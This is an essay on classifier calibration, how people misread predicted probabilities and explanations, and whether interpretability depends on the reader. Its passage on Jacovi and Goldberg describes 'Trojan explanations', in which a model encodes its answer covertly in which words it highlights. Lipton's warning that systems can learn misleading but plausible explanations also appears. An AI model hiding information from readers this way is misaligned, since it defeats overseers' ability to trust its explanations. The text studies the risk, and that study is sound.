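# The human reader in machine-learning interpretability, and how people misread predicted probabilities

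## What a classifier's probability says

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as an email to spam or not spam, or a photograph of a mole to benign or cancerous. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have already labelled, and most produce a predicted probability along with the label. This is a number between 0 and 1, which users usually see as a percentage. The label alone is often not enough to base a decision on. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a couple planning an outdoor wedding. A forecast of "no rain" is not enough for them, because the chance of rain could still be 30%, and at that level they may well move indoors.

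The percentage helps the couple only if they understand roughly what it means. Their understanding of it is therefore part of interpretability, the degree to which people can understand what a model does and why (researchers disagree about whether the definition needs to mention people at all). To identify a misreading of the number, we first need the correct reading, which takes a little arithmetic.

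### From a photograph to a percentage

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, built a classifier for people checking their own skin. They took a neural network that could already sort everyday photographs and trained it further on images of skin lesions, each diagnosed as either a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or an ordinary mole.

A network of this kind turns the pixels of a new image into one score per class. These class scores, or logits, can be any number, positive or negative, and have no unit. Suppose a lesion gets 2.0 for benign and 0.48 for cancer (invented scores, chosen to match a percentage from the study). The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

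p(class k) = exp(score k) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

Here exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(0.48) is 1.62, so the probability is 7.39 / 9.01 = 0.82 for benign and 0.18 for cancer. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters, and the calculation simplifies to the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the benign score minus the cancer score, 1.52.

To turn the probability into a label, somebody chooses a threshold, and the classifier outputs "cancer" whenever the probability of cancer reaches it. The classifier labels this lesion benign at a threshold of 0.5 and cancer at a threshold of 0.1, although the lesion's probability is the same in both cases.

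Users see very little of this on screen. One group of participants in the study saw the predicted label and the line "AI Confidence: 82". A confidence score like this is usually the probability of the label shown, so the same 82 indicates a low probability of cancer beside "benign" and a high one beside "cancer". Some displays show more. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 41 clinicians saw a bar and a number for each of seven kinds of lesion. Some systems add an explanation of why the model produced its output, such as a list of the features that counted for and against the label.

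### Calibration

The softmax function guarantees that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. It does not guarantee that 82% of the lesions with a score of 0.82 are benign. A classifier whose numbers do match the outcomes in this way is calibrated: among all cases that get probability p, a share p turn out positive. In symbols, with Y = 1 for a positive case and p̂ for the predicted probability,

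P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

For confidence scores the condition is that the label is correct, in place of the case being positive. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be right. (Which lesions make up "all cases that get 0.8" is a harder question than it looks, and the screen gives no answer to it.)

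Raw scores often fail the test, partly because of how networks learn. Training reduces a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the true class. The penalty is 0.22 for a correct label at 0.80 and 0.01 for the same label at 0.99. So even after a network labels nearly every training example correctly, training can keep reducing the penalty by pushing the probabilities towards 1. The network then gives inflated probabilities on new images, where it is right less often. Guo and colleagues found this pattern in the large image classifiers of 2017, although a study from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks. In one training run, errors on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on those images rose, which means the probabilities got worse even as the labels improved. Guo and colleagues link the problem to larger networks and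 weaker safeguards against overfitting, but don't claim that these cause it.

The usual measure of the problem is expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in each bin. Take 100 predictions. Sixty of them average 0.9 and 45 of those (75%) are correct; the other forty average 0.6 and 24 of those (60%) are correct. The error is

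0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

The error of 0.09 is an average, and none of this classifier's predictions are off by that amount. Its 90% predictions are 15 points too high, while its 60% predictions are well calibrated. Some researchers therefore also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and is 0.15 here.

Recalibration corrects a classifier's probabilities without retraining the network. An engineer sets aside some labelled cases, compares scores with outcomes, and fits a function that converts the scores into probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable constants, q = sigmoid(a × z + b). Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. On a rain-forecasting network, Nizri and colleagues cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.038 with Platt scaling and to 0.008 with isotonic regression, while accuracy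 stayed between 79% and 80%. For Cao and colleagues, isotonic regression cut the error only from 0.11 to 0.10, and they chose a related method, beta calibration, which cut it to 0.06. They had only 50 test images across ten bins and picked the method on those same images, so the exact figures deserve little weight. In their example, recalibration changed the line shown on the screen from "AI Confidence: 82" to "AI Confidence: 72".

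A recalibrated probability can become miscalibrated again. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites evidence that calibration and accuracy both deteriorate when new data differ from the training data. For example, probabilities that are well calibrated for images from a clinic may not be for snapshots from a phone.

A classifier can be well calibrated and still be useless. *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability* (Torabian and Urner, 2024) shows this with a population split evenly between two classes. A model that gives every case a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the classes. Conversely, a model that gives every positive case 0.51 and every negative case 0.49 is very poorly calibrated, even though it labels every case correctly with a threshold of 0.5.

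### Misreading, misweighting and acting

Suppose the display shows "benign" and "72", where 72 is a well-calibrated percentage probability. A user can still go wrong in several ways. She may misread the number, forming a false belief about what it means, such as that 72 is the chance of cancer. She may understand the number but misweight it, giving it too little or too much weight relative to what she can see for herself. Or she may reasonably conclude that the chance of cancer is 28% and then fail to act on it.

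Whether she should see a doctor depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, state the rule in terms of odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. Acting is worthwhile when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If missing a melanoma is nine times as bad as a needless visit to the doctor, the threshold is odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. At 28% she should go, even though the label "benign" is probably right.

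*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) divides the losses in much the same way. People can fail to extract the information from a display, to update their beliefs on it, or to choose the best action given those beliefs. The paper adds another source of loss, which is starting with a wrong belief, for instance about how common melanoma is.

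Misweighting has a formula too. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays, with and without the probabilities from an AI model, and modelled their beliefs like this:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

With b and d both equal to 1 this is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining evidence, provided the AI term leaves out whatever the radiologist has already taken into account. Say a radiologist starts at 30%, and the AI's output is four times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one. Bayes' rule takes her to 63%. If she gives the AI half its due weight (b = 0.5), she stops at 46%. The radiologists in the experiment did underweight the AI relative to their own judgement. They also treated it as an independent second opinion, although it had looked at the same X-ray as they had. The AI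 was more accurate than 78% of them, and yet seeing its probabilities did not improve their average accuracy. (Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.)

Disagreeing with a model is not necessarily a mistake. The AI in that experiment was given only the X-ray, while the radiologists sometimes also had the patient's history, which improved their diagnoses. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy patch that could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pneumonia, and without one cancer becomes more likely. Even laypeople can be right when a model is wrong. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the network classified one melanoma as benign with a raw confidence of 0.94, but 86% of the participants had correctly called it cancer before they saw the network's answer. That result partly reflects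 their tendency to call lesions cancer, which they did for 59% of all the lesions. But that tendency cannot explain why 74% of them also correctly identified as benign a harmless mole that the network classified as cancer.

### What experiments record

Researchers can record what people do with advice more easily than what they believe. In a typical experiment, participants answer a question, see the model's answer, and answer again. Researchers then count how often people who disagreed with the model switch to its answer (the switch fraction), or measure how far a numerical estimate moves towards the advice (the weight of advice). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that such measures describe how much people rely on a model, and that it is harder to measure whether they should.

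They also infer misreading rather than test for it directly. Cao and colleagues reasoned that participants who understood the confidence score would switch their answers more often when it was high. They found no such relation among participants who saw a percentage, whether raw or recalibrated. These participants may have misread the number, but they may equally have read it correctly and trusted their own judgment, or been so afraid of missing a cancer that no percentage would have changed their answers. The number of switches cannot distinguish between these explanations.

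Asking people for probabilities captures large changes in belief that a count of switched answers would miss, such as a drop from 90% to 60%. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21, before and after an AI message such as "More likely Over 21". Across 60,252 pairs of answers, beliefs moved towards the message by an average of 7 percentage points. They hardly moved when the message confirmed something the participant was already sure of, and moved most when it contradicted a strong belief. The messages contained no percentages, so the experiment is evidence about how much weight people give to advice, but not about how they read a number.

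Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's predictions as percentages and recorded their beliefs separately from their decisions to follow up. Still, the study doesn't settle whether the radiologists combined the evidence badly or combined it well from a wrong idea of how informative the AI's predictions were. In practice, misreading and misweighting are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest.

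To call participants biased, an experimenter has to give them enough information to work out the best response. Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that found fault with people's decisions, only 10 had met that condition in at least one version of the experiment. A common omission is to label a probability "the model's confidence" without saying what it is the probability of. A participant who guesses wrong about that has not obviously misread anything.

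### Appropriate reliance

The goal that most of this research shares is appropriate reliance: following a model's advice when it is likely to be right and departing from it when it is likely to be wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that try to measure it and found no agreed method. Ten of them score the cases where a person's first answer and the advice disagree and one of the two is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possible outcomes:

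| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the answer | Incorrect self-reliance |

The scheme is clear and easy to apply, but it judges people by outcomes. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this confuses the quality of a decision with luck. Someone who follows advice with an 80% chance of being right over her own guess with a 55% chance has chosen well even if the advice turns out to be wrong, but the scheme would then count her choice as over-reliance. They instead define reliance as the probability that a person follows the model when the two disagree, and compare it with the rate at which an ideal decision-maker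 with the same information would follow the model.

Whether people seem to rely on a classifier too much or too little can depend on how reliance is judged. Participants in the skin-lesion study were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the network's help, while the network alone was right 80% of the time. Cao and colleagues conclude that people relied on the network too much, because they switched to wrong advice in about half the cases where they could have. Yet participants would have scored 80% if they had adopted every suggestion, so judged by correct answers, they followed the network too little. They also followed it in the wrong cases, which can't be seen from how often they followed it. Guo and colleagues therefore measure two losses separately, one from following advice too often or too rarely and one from failing to tell good advice from bad. Showing a percentage beside the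 label is meant to reduce the second loss, but it can do so only for people who read the percentage correctly.

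## Whether interpretability belongs to the model alone or also to its reader

A display that shows "benign" and "72" may be accurate and still leave someone believing that the chance of cancer is 72%. One could say that the classifier is interpretable and this person misread it, or that nobody can call a classifier interpretable without saying for whom.

The usual definitions make interpretability depend partly on the reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of philosophical and psychological work on explanation, defines it as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Yet machine-learning researchers more often test how accurately an explanation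 describes what the model computes. This property, known as fidelity and called faithfulness by many authors, is defined without reference to a reader.

### The argument for counting the reader

The case for including the reader rests on three premises:

1. People produce an explanation so that someone can know or do something.
2. Whether the explanation succeeds depends on the belief that this person forms from it.
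3. The fidelity of the explanation does not determine that belief.

If all three are true, fidelity is not enough for an explanation to succeed.

The argument supports only a weak thesis, that an explanation's usefulness depends on a reader but its fidelity does not. An explanation may still need fidelity, and engineers can measure that without asking anyone. The strong thesis is that nothing is interpretable except to someone, so "this model is interpretable" is as incomplete as "this jacket fits". It follows from the three premises only if "interpretable" means "successfully explained to a person", and not everyone uses the word that way.

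Calibration is a helpful comparison because it depends only on a classifier's scores and the outcomes, not on who reads the scores. Whether a patient can use a score of 72, however, depends on the patient.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers used "interpretability" to mean several different things, only some of which involve a person. One is algorithmic transparency, an understanding of how the training procedure behaves. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, a mathematician can prove that training reaches a single solution, and the proof holds whoever reads it. Another is simulatability, which includes human limits in its definition because it requires that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton concludes that no family of models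 is interpretable in itself, since a huge decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

A third kind, decomposability, requires each part of a model to have an intuitive explanation. Even the weights of a linear model can fail this test. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who concludes from a positive weight that vaccines cause flu has misinterpreted it, even though the weight is accurate.

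The strong thesis is therefore true of simulatability but false of algorithmic transparency. The dispute is partly about the word "interpretable", but it affects what a developer can claim. If the strong thesis is right, a developer who has never tested a model with people has no grounds for calling it interpretable. Under the weak thesis, she can call it interpretable as long as she says she means fidelity or a particular kind of transparency and does not imply that users will understand it. The weak thesis is easier to defend and is sufficient for studying how people misread percentages.

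### What explanations are for

Not every system needs an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that ad servers, machines that sort mail by postal code and aircraft collision-avoidance systems all work without anyone interpreting their output. Either mistakes do little harm, or long experience justifies trusting the system. In their view, people need explanations when engineers could not write down everything they wanted from a model. For instance, a bank may want fair loan decisions but have no complete definition of fairness for a model to optimise.

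This incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify, as when they estimate a missile's position. A predicted probability also quantifies uncertainty. A patient can use it to understand a risk, but not to discover that the engineers trained the classifier towards the wrong goal. So a patient who reads the percentage perfectly may still have reason to ask for an explanation.

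If explanations have purposes, researchers can test whether they serve them. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds of test:

| Evaluation | Participants | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts in the field | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanation |
| Human-grounded | Often laypeople | A simplified task | People see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output |
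| Functionally-grounded | None | A formal stand-in for quality | Researchers show that their model uses fewer features than a rival |

Functionally-grounded tests are cheap and need no ethics approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate for kinds of model already validated with people, but they also accept them when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical. Using fewer features is an improvement only if it helps someone, and counting features cannot show whether it does.

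Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that explainability research has produced methods before settling what they should achieve, and that foundations must now take priority. They include the reader in those foundations, calling explainability human-centric and asking that definitions specify what a method explains and to whom. They don't propose that researchers first agree on formal definitions, prove what they can, and turn to readers later. They regard fidelity as usually necessary but rarely sufficient. For example, a counterfactual explanation, which gives a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision, can be accurate but useless if the change is to become ten years younger.

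As an exception, they allow that someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output may not need a faithful explanation. Many people who look at a confidence score want to know only that.

The demand for definitions is sound, and it applies equally to research on readers, where experimenters often leave "confidence" undefined. Practitioners seem to feel the lack at both ends. Of 34 whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share had difficulty explaining results to end users. (The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been keener to take part.)

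### How an explanation produces a belief

According to Miller, the word "explanation" covers three things: the thinking that works out an event's causes, the statement that results, and the social process of passing that knowledge on. Although the statement can be accurate by itself, the social process normally succeeds only when the other person understands the causes well enough, so its success depends on what that person believes.

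What counts as "well enough" depends on the question the person has in mind. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. Miller imagines a system that labels pictures of insects and spiders. "It has eight legs" is a good answer for someone who wonders why the label is "spider" and not "beetle", since beetles have six. It doesn't help someone who wonders why the label is not "octopus". People also expect an explanation to select one or two causes from many. The Challenger space shuttle could not have exploded without oxygen in the air, but a faulty seal is the better explanation because everyone takes the oxygen for granted. Miller concludes that truth is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

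Miller adds that probabilities make poor explanations. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam wants a cause, and will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. A probability is the right sort of answer for a patient with a mole who is asking what to do about it, rather than why the classifier chose its label. Most of Miller's evidence comes from people explaining things to each other, so he has to assume that they bring the same expectations to machines.

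Critics dispute the idea that an explanation's success depends on whether people believe it. If researchers judge explanations by their effect on people, they may reward whatever convinces. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate fidelity from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but false, the judge will rely on reasons the model never used, which may be worse than an explanation nobody believes.

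Jacovi and Goldberg want people kept out of any test of fidelity. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model, since if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation matches the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the strange ones, and make better decisions as a result. But every highlight is false as an explanation, because the marked text had nothing to do with the model's answer.

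Fidelity has its own tests. If an explanation marks certain words in a text as the most important, researchers can delete those words and run the model again. If the model's answer stays the same, the result counts against the explanation. When the explanation is itself a small model, such as a short decision tree, researchers can count how often it gives the same answer as the original model.

The objection is right about how to measure fidelity, and the weak thesis already grants this, but it does not show that fidelity is enough. The invented highlights help users while describing the model falsely, so usefulness and fidelity are different properties and need separate tests. Judging whether an explanation is faithful enough also involves the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect fidelity will probably never exist, because an explanation that simplifies a model must be wrong about it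 somewhere. They want a way to tell when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice. The fidelity required depends on what the reader wants to do with the explanation.

Fitting an explanation to its reader may also turn into persuasion. Lipton warns that developers who try to satisfy people's subjective demands may, deliberately or not, train a system to give misleading but plausible explanations. He compares this with admissions officers who credit their decisions to qualities like "leadership" when the real reason is racial or gender discrimination. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) likewise calls people's habit of attributing intentions a "double-edged sword", because explanations that rely on it can become more plausible without gaining fidelity.

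The reply is that an explanation's success depends on whether the reader's resulting belief is true. A patient who leaves reassured but mistaken has received a bad explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore want experiments to measure whether explanations improve people's performance at a specific task, rather than whether people find them plausible or satisfying. But someone has to be able to check the belief. A researcher can compare what participants think about a model with what the model does. A rejected loan applicant cannot, because she has no access to the model. A false explanation could still persuade her, and her main protection is for someone with access to test the explanation's fidelity to the model.

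### Why accuracy does not settle what people believe

Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave lower risks to patients who also had asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. An accurate explanation of a prediction would therefore list asthma as a factor that reduced the predicted risk. A doctor who knows about the treatment will take this as a warning not to use the model to decide who gets treated. Someone else could take it to mean that asthma protects people from pneumonia, and nothing in the explanation rules that out.

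The best evidence on this point comes from Jacovi and Goldberg, who also want people kept out of fidelity tests. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) examines models in which one part selects some words from a text and another makes a prediction from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second part receives no other input.

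The model may not have based its answer on what the highlighted words mean, though readers naturally assume it did. The part of the model that selects the words could work out the answer itself and pass it on in code, for example by highlighting words near the beginning of a text for "positive" and near the end for "negative", or commas for one class and full stops for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, meaning one that carries information in a form its readers do not expect.

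Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether a model could encode its decision in its choice of which words to highlight. They trained a separate network to guess the decision from the pattern of highlights alone, without the words. On a set of film reviews, where random guessing would score 50%, the network scored 69% for one model and 54% for another. As they say, this shows only that nothing guarantees the models didn't use a code; it doesn't prove that they did. They conclude that fidelity is not enough, and propose that an explanation should also match what people will take it to mean. Under their remedy, the model first predicts from the whole text, then selects words to highlight, then checks that those words support the prediction, so a reader can correctly treat the highlights as evidence for the answer.

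An experiment on song recommendations that Miller reviews also showed that more accurate explanations don't always lead to better understanding. The explanations varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they named all the causes). People understood the recommender best when explanations were both sound and complete. But completeness helped more than soundness, and people least liked explanations that were sound but incomplete.

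### Gist, verbatim detail and the meaning of an output

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses fuzzy-trace theory to explain why people draw different beliefs from the same accurate number. According to this theory, people form several mental representations of a piece of information at once. The verbatim representation keeps the exact detail, such as "a 6.1342% chance of rain", while the gist keeps the meaning, such as "basically no chance of rain". People draw on what they already know to form the gist, and do not derive it from the verbatim representation.

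Gists vary in precision, and the simplest is a category, typically "some" or "none". If two options fall in the same category, people can compare them by order, as "more" or "less", and they need the exact figures only if that fails too. The theory predicts that people prefer to decide from the least precise representation that still separates their options. Two beachgoers can therefore remember the same 6% and act differently, because one who puts it under "none" goes to the beach, while one who puts it under "some" may stay at home.

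Background knowledge can even reverse the gist. Broniatowski gives the example of a two-class classifier with 26.7% accuracy. A beginner would rank it below one with 52.4% accuracy, but an expert would see that swapping the first classifier's labels would raise its accuracy to 73.3%, while the second is barely better than chance.

Broniatowski uses the theory to distinguish explanation from interpretation, which most computer scientists treat as the same thing. In his terms, to explain an output is to describe the mechanism that produced it, and to interpret it is to say what it means for someone's purposes. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, an explanation might be that the car's computer detected an irregular flow of fuel, which is useful to a mechanic but perhaps to nobody else. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

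In his medical example, a system estimates that a patient with a sore throat has a 5–10% chance of a bacterial illness and recommends against antibiotics. An explanation would list the symptoms, the weight the model gives each one, and the sum that leads to 5–10%. An interpretation would instead be that antibiotics are very unlikely to help, that they could have unpleasant side effects, and that unnecessary use promotes resistance that harms other people.

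This distinction lets us ask what a predicted probability means without asking how the network computed it. But the interpretation in the example goes beyond the probability by turning 5–10% into "virtually nil" and adding reasons not to prescribe. Broniatowski acknowledges that an experienced doctor could decide from the same estimate that it is better to be safe than sorry. Whoever writes the gist for the screen has already chosen between those two responses. The worry about persuasion is most serious here because the text steers the decision even though it contains no false statement about the model.

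Broniatowski also reviews evidence that readers differ systematically. People with more mathematical ability make better sense of percentages and fractions, and some people enjoy mental effort more than others. He infers that no single measure of interpretability can apply to everyone, although researchers could define one for a particular audience. The evidence for fuzzy-trace theory comes largely from experiments on memory, reading and risky choices. He applies the theory to classifiers mostly by analogy, and some of the direct evidence he cites is preliminary.

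One objection from AI safety is that specialists inspect advanced models for dangerous behaviour, so it may not matter whether laypeople understand the findings. Similarly, many people misuse significance tests, but good statisticians know what a test does and does not show. For expert readers, an accurate explanation might be almost enough to produce the right belief.

Relying on trained specialists is a reasonable way to make the problem smaller, since a laboratory can train ten specialists more easily than it can redesign an explanation for millions of users. But specialists misread explanations too, as experiments with data scientists have found, and expertise in one field does not carry over to another. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal computations), Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that explanations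 may be clear to researchers in that field but opaque to experts in the model's subject, or the reverse. Safety can also depend on ordinary users, who may be the first to notice that a model is making decisions for a bad reason. And training specialists helps little with a skin classifier, whose percentages go straight to people with no training.

### Measuring what a reader gains

Barez and colleagues say researchers should evaluate an explanation on five dimensions, one of which concerns the reader. The other four concern the model and don't require human participants: whether the explanation credits the right components, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it stays the same when irrelevant details change, and whether the components it names really cause the behaviour. A good method should do well on all five, which is close to the weak thesis.

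Their main measure for the human dimension is explanation utility, the improvement in people's ability to predict what the model will do on new inputs:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Suppose engineers correctly predict a model's output in 60% of new cases without an explanation and in 75% with one. The explanation's utility for them is the gain in accuracy, 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. If the same explanation lowers a group of doctors' accuracy from 60% to 55%, its utility for them is −0.05. With equal numbers in each group, the average utility is 0.05, which matches neither group's result. A utility score therefore applies to an explanation as read by a particular group, and it can differ between groups even when the model and the explanation stay the same.

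A meaningless explanation is less likely to score well on this measure than on a satisfaction questionnaire. The random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, for example, would teach people nothing about what the model does with a new text, so their utility should be near zero. But readers can predict a model well from a false account of its workings if the account happens to give the right answers on the test cases, so an explanation with high utility still needs a test of fidelity. Low utility is also ambiguous, because readers may have misread the explanation, ignored it, or already known enough to predict the model without it.

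Barez and colleagues define debugging utility in the same way, with "error fixed" in place of "correct prediction". They also propose measuring whether different people interpret an explanation alike, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. But a high kappa doesn't show that people are correct. If everyone who sees "benign" and "72" wrongly believes that the chance of cancer is 72%, kappa is still 1.

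Such studies take time and money, as Barez and colleagues admit, and the results depend on the task. They also criticise current practice for paying more attention to whether explanations are understandable than to whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that researchers optimise fidelity scores without checking whether the scores matter to anyone's work. Both complaints can be right, because a field can neglect fidelity in some papers and readers in others. To save time and money, Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest treating each automatic score as a hypothesis. Researchers would first test with people whether a higher score goes with better performance at a given task and, if it does, use the score in place of people for that task.

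### The reader in law

The law addresses both an explanation's fidelity and its reader. In the United States, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act demands fidelity by requiring a lender who refuses credit to give the principal reasons and, as Broniatowski quotes it, to "accurately describe the factors actually considered". The preamble to the European Union's data protection law mentions a right to obtain an explanation of an automated decision and to challenge it. Lipton argues that such an explanation must make falsifiable claims and offer a way to change the decision if those claims are false. He leaves open how anyone could prove an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing".

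The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to the argument about readers. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations and professionals who use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to interpret the output correctly and to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

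Under the Act as adopted, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest.

The word "correctly" in Article 14 implies that an output has a correct interpretation and that a user can get it wrong. Displaying an accurate percentage would not be enough if the people overseeing the system predictably misunderstood what it meant. But neither article prescribes a test of what users believe, and a provider might try to meet the requirement by adding a paragraph to the instructions. Experiments on readers would be needed to find out whether that paragraph works.

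## How people misread explanations of predictions

The argument for taking the reader into account depends on the factual claim that an accurate explanation can still leave someone with a false belief. Most experiments on this claim use feature-attribution explanations, which score each part of the input, such as a word in a review or an applicant's income, by how much it contributed to the model's output. One way to get the scores is to delete or mask each part in turn and record how much the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several others. A saliency map displays the scores as colour or shading over the input, so that the most influential pixels or words stand out. It shows readers which parts of the input the model relied on, but not how the model used them.

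To test cleanly whether people misread explanations, researchers need an explanation they know to be accurate and a record of what people believe after seeing it. Few studies have both. In some, nobody checked whether the explanation was accurate. Others record only people's decisions, which can go wrong for reasons other than misreading.

### Judging highlighted words

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can read the shading on a word correctly. The researchers showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with each word shaded according to an importance score. For one word in each sentence, participants rated how important it had been "to the model" from 1 to 7. There was no model, and the researchers had drawn the scores at random to learn how people read any pattern of shading, including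 patterns that make no sense. The shading was therefore the only information about importance, and nothing else about a word should have affected its rating.

Across 7,500 ratings, participants rated short words as less important than the shading warranted, and gave higher ratings to emotionally charged words and to words in short sentences. Their ratings also drifted as the experiment went on. The word-length effect probably comes from the display, since longer words have a larger coloured area. It appeared again in a German fact-checking task and in a test with attribution scores from a real model, but disappeared when the researchers replaced the shading with bar charts.

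The effect of emotional words is harder to call a misreading, because participants believed that the model was judging whether reviews were positive or negative. Someone who sees heavy shading on "Don" in "Great Service, Thanks Don" may read the shading correctly but doubt that a sensible model would rely on the name. Such doubts do not explain the effect of word length.

### Inferring what an explanation leaves out

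People can also read everything in an explanation correctly and then infer things that aren't in it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for this in 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models estimated the risk of a chronic disease from up to seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Half the participants saw explanations of a decision tree, and the other half of a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. Both models are simple enough to read directly, so the researchers could be sure that every explanation was accurate.

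Each participant saw four explanations:

- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall
- a plot of how one person's prediction would change as two of the measurements varied
- a counterfactual, giving a small change that would reverse the prediction
- the model itself, as a tree or an equation

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement true or false, but not the other. For example, participants could not infer from the bar chart whether raising BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk, because the bars show how much a measurement affects the prediction but not in which direction.

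On the statements that the explanation settled, 85% of participants were right about the plot, 68% about the bar chart, 53% about the counterfactual and 50% about the model itself. They did much worse on the open statements. The best result was for the counterfactual, where 39% correctly answered "cannot infer", compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. Participants who did well on the settled statements did no better on the open ones. With the bar chart and the model itself, participants who drew an unsupported conclusion were also more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

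This is the most direct evidence for the premise, because the explanations were accurate and the questions were about belief. It may still overstate the problem, since some participants probably answered from prior knowledge that a high BMI goes with diabetes, and others may have avoided "cannot infer" because it felt like giving up. Xuan and colleagues also conclude that the easiest explanations are the most misleading, but their data only partly support this. Participants found the model itself as hard to follow as the counterfactuals, yet they over-interpreted it about as often as they did the two easy charts.

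Saliency maps over text similarly show which words mattered to a model but not how the model related them. In Sun's example, a fact-checking model compares a claim with a piece of evidence. Highlights on "Rodney" and "California" don't show that the model matched "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence. Readers have to infer that link and may infer a different one.

### Comparing an explanation with one's own

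How do people fill such gaps? Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that readers start by assuming that the model thinks as they do. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn themselves to justify each possible label, and they favour the label whose map matches best. In symbols, for an image with two candidate labels,

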